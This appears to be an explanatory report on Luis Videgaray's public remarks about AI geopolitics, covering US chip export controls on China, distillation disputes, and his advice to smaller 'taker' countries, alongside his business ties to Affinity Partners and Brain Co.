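# Luis Videgaray on AI and the rivalry between the United States and China

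## Who is Luis Videgaray, and where has he spoken about AI and geopolitics?

Luis Videgaray is a Mexican economist who served as finance minister from 2012 to 2016 and as foreign minister in 2017 and 2018. Since 2019 he has directed the AI Policy for the World Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies how relations between states affect the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The most important of those relations is the rivalry between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in building advanced AI. Videgaray has spoken about it publicly only a few times, usually briefly and in talks on broader subjects. His latest known remarks on it are from August 2024.

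### Chips, models and the supply chain

AI chips are specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. American firms design most of them, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Export controls are government rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods or technology abroad. The United States applies them to advanced chips bound for China and to the equipment for making such chips. A foundation model, which Videgaray also calls the base layer, is a large general model on which others build applications. The AI supply chain consists of the chips, data, foundation models and applications, often from several countries, that make up an AI product.

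Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist and colleague of Videgaray's, said in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022) that organisations using machine learning increasingly pay others to create their training data and even to train their models, which lengthens the chain of businesses a service passes through before it reaches a consumer. Videgaray gave an example from banking that September in MIT News' *Q&A*, where he described financial technology firms that supply large banks and small credit unions with tools for deciding who gets a loan. If such a tool treats a borrower unfairly, the cause may lie with the lender, the tool's maker or a supplier further back, and he asked who is then accountable. Export controls on chips act near the start of this chain. They make foundation models harder to build in the country that cannot buy the chips, which in turn affects everyone who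 uses the models.

### Career

Videgaray studied economics, earning an undergraduate degree from ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and a doctorate from MIT in 1998. He worked in investment banking before entering government. As finance minister, he led the drafting of Mexico's law on financial technology and a reform to increase competition in telecommunications, so he had worked on regulating new technology before he turned to AI.

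As foreign minister, he managed Mexico's relations with the first Trump White House, including the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with the United States and Canada. In that job he bargained directly with Washington on behalf of a much smaller economy. He also led a Mexican initiative on AI at the United Nations in 2017.

MIT News announced his appointment in July 2019 in *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. More than 20 countries already had AI strategies, but he thought they overlooked how AI interacts with geopolitics. The project, a collaboration between the MIT Sloan School of Management and the new MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, adopted democratic values, diversity and inclusion, and de-escalation as its guiding principles. He planned a year of work ending in a report with recommendations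 for governments, businesses and universities. The project ran longer than planned. The college still named him as the project's director in May 2022, and an undated MIT Sloan faculty page lists him as director and senior lecturer.

He has also co-chaired MIT's AI Policy Forum with Mądry and Asu Ozdaglar, a deputy dean of the computing college. MIT formed the forum in late 2020 to bring officials, companies and academics together on the practical design of AI policy, after years of discussion that was mostly about principles.

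Videgaray's training in economics shows when he talks about AI. In his April 2024 lecture at Princeton, published as a transcript by Princeton (2024), he called himself an economist and explained the market for foundation models by its high fixed costs and economies of scale, which give large producers lower costs per unit than small ones. He also said that coming from the developing world was one reason for his optimism about what AI could do there.

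### Business interests

Videgaray is an investor as well as an academic. In 2023 he became a partner at Affinity Partners, the private equity firm of Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and he leads its AI practice, according to the World Economic Forum's 2025 profile *Luis Videgaray Caso*. He met Kushner during Trump's 2016 campaign, according to Ynet's *Jared Kushner launches AI startup with top Israeli tech entrepreneur*. Affinity manages more than $4.8 billion, most of it from Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds.

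Affinity was still investing in late 2026. Raw Story's *Jared Kushner concealed stakes in weapons maker chasing 'ongoing global conflicts'* (2026), relaying a report in The Atlantic, put its holding in Arxis, a defence supplier in Connecticut, at nearly 700,000 shares. Kushner was still running the firm while helping to negotiate for the United States over Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, according to *Jared Kushner Negotiates for America as His Firm Takes Millions* (2026), a piece in the newsletter The Intellectualist that cites White House records and securities filings. A limited search found no confirmation that Videgaray still held his post then. If he did, the head of his firm was also negotiating for the United States, one of the two powers whose rivalry he studies.

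His second interest is Brain Co., a San Francisco company that sells AI software to governments and large firms. It operated in secret from 2024 until September 2025, when it announced a $30 million financing round led by Affinity and Gil Capital, the firm of the technology investor Elad Gil (Brain Co., 2025). The company reported ten customers among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies and a "strategic relationship" with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, then head of applications at OpenAI, invested in the round. Brain Co.'s early products included software for processing construction permits, managing energy use in factories and organising patient care in hospitals.

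Accounts of Videgaray's role in Brain Co. differ. The company named him as one of four people who "incubated" it, with Gil, Kushner and the entrepreneur Eric Wu. Calcalist, in *Jared Kushner and Elad Gil launch Brain Co., raising $30M Series A*, reported that Kushner co-founded it with Gil and Videgaray, and Ynet reported that all three attended the February 2024 meeting that led to the company. Wu, its chairman, gave a different account in a text published in Sourcery's *Elad Gil, Jared Kushner & Eric Wu on AI in the Enterprise*. He described a conversation between Kushner and Gil alone, named himself and three others as co-founders, and wrote that Videgaray "joined as a board member". Because Wu knew first-hand who held which title, "board member" is the safer description, though by the company's account Videgaray also helped create it.

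In October 2025, Inception, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, announced an agreement with Brain Co. to jointly develop AI products for public services, healthcare and energy (Inception, 2025). Brain Co. was still active in 2026, when a staff hackathon produced software listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Brain Co. News & Updates*.

### Where interests and views meet

The 2019 and 2022 interviews predate Videgaray's business ties to Affinity and Brain Co., so neither company can have influenced them. The Princeton lecture came about two months after the meeting that led to Brain Co. Neither Videgaray nor his host, the economist Markus Brunnermeier, mentioned Brain Co. or Affinity during the lecture.

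The closest overlap is in the use of AI in government. Videgaray told the Princeton audience that he was very optimistic about it. His main example was construction permits, where he thought AI could make decisions faster and less open to corruption. He said he knew of a case he was "close to" but did not name it. Brain Co. later put construction permits first in its list of problems solved. No available source shows that this was the case he meant, but a listener in 2024 could not have known that he might have a commercial stake in the example.

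In the same lecture, he also doubted that developing countries gain much from data and compute sovereignty, a policy of keeping data and computing power inside a country and under its control. Companies that build applications on American models have an easier market where governments take that advice. His call for countries to set clear liability rules is less convenient for these companies. The rules would apply to firms that deploy AI products "directly or indirectly" in a country's territory, and would cover Brain Co. as well as OpenAI.

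Videgaray was inclined to think that very large closed models, which users reach only through their owners, would stay ahead of models that anyone can download, though he called the question open. He may have an interest in that outcome because of Brain Co.'s link with OpenAI.

American chip policy matters to his business partners too. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 and American technology companies are developing in Abu Dhabi. Such a campus needs large numbers of AI chips, so Washington's terms for exporting them to the Gulf affect both Brain Co.'s partner and the states that finance Affinity. Videgaray does not discuss chip exports to the Gulf in his published interviews or the Princeton transcript.

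One of Videgaray's opinions, on how to regulate AI, is on record from both before and after he went into business. In May 2022 he described a choice between regulating what goes into an AI system, such as its training data, and regulating what comes out of it, such as a lending decision, but he did not take a side. By April 2024 he favoured regulating outcomes. He gave the technical reason that AI changes too fast for a law about inputs to stay relevant for long. ChatGPT had appeared between the two statements, which makes that reason credible, and nothing in the record shows that a business interest shaped this view or any of his others.

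### The public record

The July 2019 article is the earliest substantial source for Videgaray's views on AI and great-power rivalry. MIT's news office wrote it to announce his appointment, and it mixes short quotations with paraphrase. It is good evidence of the concerns he brought to the university, but it contains nothing on chips or export controls.

On 19 February 2020, Videgaray spoke at the Starr Forum, MIT's series of public events on international affairs. The evidence for this lecture is an announcement by The Boston Calendar (2020), which lists the time, place and speaker. A limited search found no MIT report of what he said.

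Videgaray, Mądry and Ozdaglar each answered different questions in the two written MIT interviews of 2022. In May he discussed the design of AI laws and mentioned China only as one of several jurisdictions making new rules. In September he discussed finance, and neither answer deals with the rivalry. Government Technology also reported remarks he made at an AI Policy Forum symposium, where he argued that principles may be universal but policies have to fit local conditions. For example, a country with few doctors may accept a less accurate diagnostic tool than a country with many.

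On 19 January 2023, Videgaray gave a talk of about twenty minutes, titled "Geopolitics and Artificial Intelligence Policy", at an event for companies. The event's programme is in MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Geopolitics and Business Strategy* (2023). Despite the talk's title, the abstract discusses new laws and regulations and their effect on business, and doesn't mention the United States, China or chips. The programme points to a video but includes no transcript, so it shows his subject but not his opinions.

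The Princeton lecture of 25 April 2024, part of Brunnermeier's webinar series Markus' Academy, is the fullest source. It was about regulating AI and lasted about an hour, including questions. The passage on the United States and China takes about a minute. In a poll beforehand, 6% of the audience chose geopolitics as the main concern for AI regulation, while 52% chose ethics.

Princeton published both a transcript and a summary of the lecture. The transcript is the better evidence, despite errors such as "Entropic" for the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary, *The Race to Regulate AI* (2024), the United States and China are each trying to hinder the other's progress. But in the transcript, Videgaray speaks of policies to slow down competing countries, "particularly in China", and his examples are restrictions on chips and the tools for making them. He does not mention any Chinese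 measure against the United States. The summary also reverses his definition of horizontal regulation, by which he meant one law that covers all industries.

In August 2024 he was the guest on an almost 90-minute episode of the podcast *Before AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. Chartable's *Luis Videgaray* lists a segment on the geopolitics of AI from 51:03 to 1:11:31, about twenty times as long as the corresponding passage at Princeton. The listing has no transcript, and its short description does not give his position.

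MIT Sloan's undated faculty page includes a quotation to the effect that buyers should leave AI suppliers who refuse to adapt their terms. MIT Seminar XXI's *Luis Videgaray Session Overview*, also undated, lists him as a speaker in a programme for American national security officials but does not describe the session.

A limited search found no public statement by him on AI from 2025 or 2026, but it included only one query of Spanish-language news and may have missed interviews in the Mexican press. His last known remarks on the US-China rivalry were made more than two years before December 2026.

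## How does he see the US–China contest over AI and chips?

In July 2019, Videgaray warned that treating AI as an arms race would harm people around the world. In April 2024, he described how the United States was restricting chips to slow China down, but he is not known to have said whether he supports or opposes the restrictions.

### The warning against an arms race

The three principles of his MIT project grew out of worries about AI and political power. The principle of democratic values came from a concern about how governments use AI. He told MIT News that some countries were starting to adopt it "for social control" instead of to improve the quality of life, and that it could erode democracy where institutions are weak. He did not name China or any other country. Diversity and inclusion meant bringing poorer countries into a debate that the leading countries dominated. De-escalation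 meant lowering the risk of conflict through practical collaboration on AI between countries.

De-escalation bears most directly on the rivalry. Journalists were already calling the worldwide growth of AI an arms race, and Videgaray thought it was dangerous to see it that way. He argued that if governments care more about beating a rival than about privacy, bias or the transparency of algorithms, companies and states will give those concerns less weight when they develop AI. The resulting technology would be worse, and it would spread to other countries. He said its impact around the world "could be quite worrisome".

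The same article suggests why a government might behave this way. MIT News paraphrases Videgaray as saying that a country that puts no meaningful limits on the use of data could gain a competitive edge. One can infer that this would give stricter countries a motive to relax their own rules.

Videgaray gave no example of a government that had already given up privacy to win. He also did not say in 2019 which of his principles should come first when they conflict. For example, a country might refuse to sell chips to a rival that uses AI to control its population. This would serve democratic values by making that control harder, but it would work against de-escalation.

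### The April 2024 account

In his Princeton lecture, Videgaray said AI had become "in the eyes of many, a race". Three or four years earlier, he said, the consensus was that the United States and China were two superpowers competing head to head. He said generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had since put the United States ahead because most of its development had happened there.

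Videgaray described the restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools as an attempt to slow down competitors, particularly China. The restrictions on tools reinforce those on chips, because if the United States blocked only chips, China could buy the tools and make its own. He also said that Chinese and American academics were communicating much less than before.

Governments also compete through spending, though Videgaray did not present this as part of the rivalry. Earlier in the lecture, he mentioned the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chip production, and said that governments in places such as China often act as venture capitalists.

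He leaves out how early Washington began. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), President Biden's staff spent his first two years in office preparing the controls, and Biden had approved them by early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. American officials already believed that their country led in AI and that its lead was at risk, so the controls were not a reaction to the success of generative AI. At the time, by Videgaray's account, most observers still saw the two powers as well matched.

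Videgaray did not tell the Princeton audience whether he thought the controls were wise or effective. He moved directly to the countries that use foundation models but do not develop them. If he has given an opinion on the controls, it is most likely in the August 2024 podcast, though the podcast's public listing does not mention one.

### Does China leave AI unregulated?

In the Princeton lecture, Videgaray called it a misconception that China does not care about laws and gains an advantage from a lack of regulation. He said China was the first country he knew of to enact AI laws, and he called them quite sophisticated. He added that they also protect a form of government different from democracy, so they may not be relevant to other jurisdictions.

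The 2024 remark is consistent with the 2019 worry about loose data rules. The 2019 article described what could happen if some country put no meaningful limits on the use of data, while the 2024 remark was about whether China has AI laws. A country can have strict rules on what a chatbot may tell its users and still give the state wide access to personal data. Given the later remark, though, the 2019 article is not evidence that Videgaray thinks China is ahead because it doesn't regulate.

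A discussion at the Washington think tank Brookings (2023) supports what he said about Chinese law. One speaker described regulators with different aims. The speaker had heard that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which prioritizes security and control, would "lock it all down" if it could. The Ministry of Science and Technology was also working on an AI law, and the speaker thought this might leave more room for innovation.

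The same speaker said that censorship limits the amount and quality of training data available in China. If so, some Chinese rules put the country's developers at a disadvantage, whereas the 2019 article described an advantage. The speaker did not quantify that disadvantage, and American developers were also short of data.

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States announced controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Wire China reported that the Biden administration expected them to have drawbacks. It would have to press allies to comply, which meant negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, where companies make essential chipmaking machines. It also risked hurting the sales of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100.

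Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and software, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, avoided criticising in public. A month later the departing Biden administration issued more chip rules that also affected many third countries. Nvidia objected strongly to these, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025).

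The Trump administration has tightened and then loosened the controls. In early 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By July Nvidia expected to resume sales. Axios (2025) reported that John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China and had strongly supported the restriction, wanted the Commerce Department to explain the change. The United Steelworkers union was also uneasy, because its liaison saw America's lead in AI as a source of jobs.

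The administration made a larger change in December 2025, when it announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called this a "sea change" the next day at a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He pointed out that restrictions on advanced computing had been at the core of technology policy under both Biden and Trump.

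A rule issued in January 2026 set the terms for these sales. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies exporting to China and Macau must give extensive new information to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants the licences. The agency is likely to refuse sales linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programmes. It also looks closely at customers in third countries who use the chips remotely, because a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad. Even if the agency grants a licence, Beijing can still keep the chips out or discourage Chinese companies from buying them.

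Refusing to sell chips for surveillance is relevant to Videgaray's 2019 principles because it could limit the use of AI for social control, which he had warned about. But this works only if the exporter and the agency know what the buyer will do with the chips, and that is hard to check once the chips are in China.

David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, "thanks in significant part" to export controls. But he complained that American policy had become less clear. The administration still meant to keep the most advanced American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell series, out of China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and for pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. He said the government had not yet achieved these aims.

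Videgaray's description of a government trying to slow China down therefore fits only part of American policy in 2026. Washington still withholds the best chips but has agreed to license one it previously kept from Chinese buyers.

### The American lead and distillation

Videgaray said in 2024 that the United States was ahead, and it still was in December 2026. The lead was small, with the best Chinese models some months behind the strongest American ones. Many of those Chinese models were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

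The gap in chips is wider. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. These figures compare individual chips. Each country's total computing power also depends on how many chips its companies can make, buy or rent.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be one reason Chinese models are closer to American models than Chinese chips are to American chips. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

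In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that, according to one unnamed American official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing products.

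Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, because a developer can collect a model's answers over the internet. If the American official is right, stricter chip rules alone would not widen the lead again, and Washington would also have to limit who can use American models and how. If Chinese developers' own work explains more of their progress, limiting access would achieve less. The claims about distillation's importance come from anonymous people, some close to one side, so it is unclear which account is right. Videgaray has made no known statement on distillation.

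### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne reported the details that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

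The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so foreign companies could keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, also from October 2026, that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

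In 2024, Videgaray mentioned only American measures to slow China. By late 2026 China was preparing restrictions too, but its draft would hold back American AI much less than American chip controls hold back Chinese AI, because American companies do not depend on China for advanced models as Chinese companies have depended on American chips.

### The case for the controls

The best argument for the controls is that computing power decides who leads in AI. Feith argued that a country with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and use more powerful systems. If China cannot buy the best chips or the machines to make them, it falls behind on all three, and the United States keeps an advantage that matters for its security.

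Some of what Videgaray said at Princeton would support this argument. He expected the next foundation models to cost over a billion dollars each, and he was inclined to think very large closed models had an edge. The more AI depends on scale, the more a shortage of chips should hurt. But he did not apply this reasoning to China, and he attributed the American lead to generative AI without crediting the controls.

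Feith's figures are good evidence that Chinese chips are weaker, but they are less useful for judging the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies were already behind in making advanced chips before October 2022 and might have stayed behind anyway. Feith was also arguing for stricter rules, so his estimate for 2027 should be treated with more caution than his comparison of existing chips.

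### The case against them

Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to stop depending on American technology. In an interview with the newsletter aiproem, the analyst Paul Triolo said that the question of whether China can catch up with Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is too narrow. China has responded with a broader effort that includes chipmaking tools, memory, software and cloud computing. Software matters because developers write programs for a particular company's chips, using platforms such as Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei has built alternatives, and Chinese developers who switch to them may not return even if Washington lifts the controls.

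China also shows signs of progress on chipmaking machines. In *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, a podcast from CSIS, another Washington think tank, McGuire discussed reports of a Chinese prototype for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print the finest circuits on chips. A prototype is a long way from mass production, but a working Chinese machine would weaken the controls on tools that Videgaray mentioned.

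Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, questions how much more AI developers can gain by adding chips. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that they already use enormous numbers of them, that a further tenfold increase is "near impossible", and that they need other ways to improve their models. If he is right, an advantage in chips will matter less over time. His criticism of the race itself resembles Videgaray's 2019 warning, but rests more on engineering and less on privacy or democracy.

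The controls may also have made it harder for researchers to work together. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* includes a segment on how they have discouraged collaboration on AI safety. Videgaray mentioned the decline in academic contact right after he mentioned the chip restrictions, but he did not say the restrictions caused it. Visa rules, security investigations and Chinese limits on sharing data could all have contributed.

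The controls have probably helped the United States keep its advantage in chips, but they have not kept Chinese models far behind. It is harder to assess whether either government has weakened privacy or transparency rules in order to win, as Videgaray feared in 2019. The two countries have become more adversarial, as he expected, but their disputes over chips and distillation are not evidence that either has weakened those rules.

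## What does the contest mean for countries that do not build advanced AI?

In his April 2024 Princeton lecture, Videgaray said that the geopolitics of AI extended beyond the United States and China. He saw a divide between "makers", the few countries that build foundation models, and "takers", the many that only use them. He advised takers to demand guarantees from foreign suppliers and set clear liability rules, and he doubted that keeping data and computing power at home was an efficient policy. In June 2026 the American government abruptly barred foreigners from two of the most advanced models. Videgaray is not known to have said how countries could prepare for such a ban.

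### Makers and takers

The division comes from the cost of building the base layer. Training a foundation model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Videgaray expected the next models to cost at least a billion dollars. To recover that much, a developer with a million users would need $1,000 from each, while one with a billion users would need $1. Running the model costs extra, but the smaller developer still can't match the larger one's price.

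He also mentioned network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. He did not say how they arise in AI, but one likely way is that programmers write tools for the most popular models, and those tools attract more users. He said that universities already struggled to compete at this level, which left very large technology companies and probably governments as the remaining competitors.

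Brunnermeier asked whether smaller emerging economies had more to gain from global rules. Videgaray agreed, but added that "for AI purposes, most countries are small". A country with a large population and economy can still be small by this measure if it cannot both pay for a foundation model and find enough users for it. He did not think the group of model makers was closed, and mentioned France as offering "an interesting alternative".

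Later figures support him. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to data from the research firm Epoch AI reported in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan lists Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral among the few prominent developers of large models elsewhere. In April 2026 Cohere announced it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, so even developers in rich countries are combining to gain scale.

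Videgaray was more hopeful about the rest of the supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the slides for a lecture he gave in Barbados on 25 November 2024. The slides show few suppliers of foundation models "upstream", but describe AI as becoming easier and much cheaper to build "downstream", where companies adapt those models to particular tasks. He expected an "explosion" of downstream AI in start-ups, corporations and even governments, and called AI "in many ways, a global equalizer".

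But cheap entry does not guarantee a large share of the profits. A company in Barbados that builds on a foreign model usually pays the supplier for each use, and its competitors can build a similar product on the same model. Neither the slides nor the Princeton lecture covers how makers and takers divide the income.

### The Costa Rica example

Videgaray used Costa Rica to show how this dependence weakens regulation. In his example, a Costa Rican developer builds a product on an American foundation model, with data from Europe and tools from Asia. These parts work together in real time, and the model probably runs on computers abroad. The government has direct authority over the developer but not over the foreign suppliers.

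Suppose the product helps banks decide on loans and starts to reject some applicants unfairly. The regulator can question the developer and inspect its code. But the fault may lie in the European data or in the American model, which the developer uses over the internet and cannot examine. The American company may also have changed the model since the regulator last tested the product. To find the cause, the regulator would need records from foreign companies that may have no duty to provide them.

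A country that does not build advanced AI can still fine a local developer or ban its product, but it cannot easily trace a fault to its source and have the responsible company correct it. The local developer may then bear the penalty for its supplier's mistake.

### Guarantees before sovereignty

Videgaray wanted governments to make the foreign supplier answerable too, by demanding guarantees from companies that deploy AI in their territory, "directly or indirectly", and setting clear rules on liability. "Indirectly" matters in the Costa Rican case because the American company may deal only with the developer, not with the bank or the borrower. Governments should also regulate the applications and customised models that local companies make, since those are within their reach.

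He gave this advice in most detail when Brunnermeier asked whether a country like Lesotho should spend more on AI regulation or wait and copy what worked elsewhere. Videgaray replied that a small country would mostly build applications and customise other companies' models, so it should regulate that work. He said it should also ask what guarantees OpenAI and Anthropic were giving its developers and its people.

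His advice for small Caribbean islands was similar. He would "probably not" recommend that they write their own AI laws, and he named Saint Lucia as a place with very different needs from the United States. But he thought they should examine the terms of service under which they connect to the AI supply chain, and work out how to enforce those terms and protect local consumers and developers. None of the nine recommendations in the Barbados slides is for a national AI law.

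Lesotho, with just over two million people, has little bargaining power, and a large AI company might withdraw from the country rather than accept liability there. Videgaray did not say how such a country could make a supplier accept it. Several small countries could negotiate together, but the slides on cross-border cooperation prioritize exchanging information and do not mention joint bargaining.

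Videgaray argued only tentatively against data and compute sovereignty. He said it was "not clear" that sovereignty was an efficient route, given the economies of scale, and that in such a world it was "not necessarily the right policy question". The summary from Markus' Academy presents these remarks as a firmer order of priorities, with guarantees and liability first.

The economic reasoning is sound but limited. Each unit of computing probably costs more in a small national data centre than in a giant one, and a country that stores all its data at home still needs a model to process it. The Tony Blair Institute also concluded that full self-sufficiency is "too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, simply impossible".

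The advice also suits Videgaray's business interests, since Brain Co. sells AI applications to governments. In Barbados he recommended changing government rules for buying AI. According to the Central Bank of Barbados's *The Future of AI Policy*, he said it made little sense to ask a seller for ten years of past deployments when the technology was six months old. His point is reasonable, but the change would also help Brain Co. because it is a new company.

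### When the supplier's government cuts off access

A supplier's guarantee gives a country little protection if the supplier's government can forbid it to deliver. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, "unprecedented".

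Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. After weeks of negotiation, it had offered the European Union, a US ally, access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again by 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

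A guarantee might have entitled a Costa Rican developer to compensation, but it could not have kept the product running. Even compensation would be doubtful, because commercial contracts often excuse a supplier when the law prevents it from fulfilling them.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Nolan that the episode had "woken everyone up" to the danger of depending on a single supplier. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) argued that a customer has real autonomy only if it can run the same system elsewhere and keep operating when outside services shut down. Gomez has an interest in this argument because Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers.

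Gomez and Videgaray agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Gomez accepts that most countries cannot own every layer of the supply chain and should share the work with allies. He also thinks that storing data locally achieves little if a foreign company still controls the software. Videgaray judged sovereignty by its efficiency, while Gomez treats it as protection against losing access. Such protection can be worth buying even if it costs more in years when access is not disrupted.

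Videgaray's record contains no direct answer to this objection. At Princeton he did not discuss a cut-off. In Barbados he told the government to "preserve optionality", but he was talking about uncertainty over how fast AI would improve. MIT Sloan's *A good AI program must start with good data* advises leaving inflexible vendors, but that advice, which may not be Videgaray's own, works only if another vendor is free to sell. In June 2026 OpenAI also limited its newest models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request, so switching between American companies might not have helped.

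A country can reduce the risk without building its own foundation model. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies what it depends on at each layer, uses several suppliers and insists on systems that it can move from one supplier to another. This is compatible with Videgaray's economics and deals with a cut-off better than guarantees alone. It is harder to say how much a country should spend on it. The June order proves that the danger is real, but it lasted less than three weeks and covered two models from one company, so it is little evidence of how often a cut-off will recur.

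### Pressure to pick sides

A limited search found no statement by Videgaray on whether other countries should side with the United States or China, or try to avoid choosing. At Princeton he said being a taker "creates tensions", but did not explain what those tensions were. American export rules and Mexico's main trade agreement show the kind of pressure such countries face.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would have had largely free access to advanced AI chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have been refused them in most cases. All other countries, including Mexico, Costa Rica, Lesotho and Saint Lucia, were in the middle tier.

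Washington would normally have granted licences for a middle-tier country until it reached its allocation, and then refused more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips would not have counted towards the cap. The White House said a government could double its allocation by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. This gave countries that wanted more chips a strong reason to move closer to Washington.

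The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with its caps. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", AP reported. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). It also launched the American AI Exports Program that month to promote sales abroad, which an analysis from Fudan University treats as a separate policy.

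The department formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Mexico is not on the list, so it has easier access to chips than the Diffusion Rule would have given it.

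The new rule exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An American cloud company may therefore be able to bring chips into Brazil without a licence when a Brazilian competitor cannot. This makes compute sovereignty harder for Brazil to achieve and gives it another reason to rent compute from American companies.

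The rule also affects data centres in countries that are not on the list. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. A data centre in Mexico may therefore have to choose between buying American chips and serving large Chinese customers.

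Mexico was under pressure over China before the current contest over AI chips. As foreign minister, Videgaray managed the renegotiation of NAFTA for Mexico. The talks ran from August 2017 to September 2018 and produced the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), according to the Congressional Research Service.

Article 32.10 of the USMCA covers free trade agreements between a member and a "non-market country", a category that includes China. A member must tell the other two at least three months before it starts negotiating one, according to the law firm Kelley Drye, and must let them review the full text at least 30 days before signing. The text published in October 2018, reproduced in *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018), provides that entering such an agreement "shall allow the other Parties to terminate this Agreement on six-month notice". The other two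 could then replace the USMCA with an agreement between themselves.

The article does not prohibit a free trade agreement with China, but it requires notification, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described as a deterrent. The deterrent is strong for Mexico, which sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States. But the requirement covers only free trade agreements, so Mexico can buy Chinese chips or use Chinese models without triggering it.

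The United States may want the agreement to require closer alignment. Before the agreement's 2026 review, the US Trade Representative showed interest in changes that would "promote alignment on economic security with Mexico and Canada", according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Videgaray has made no known comment on Article 32.10. He took part in the negotiations for a government that accepted the clause to keep its access to the American market, but this does not show that he thinks other countries should align with Washington on AI.

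### Closed models and Chinese open-weight models

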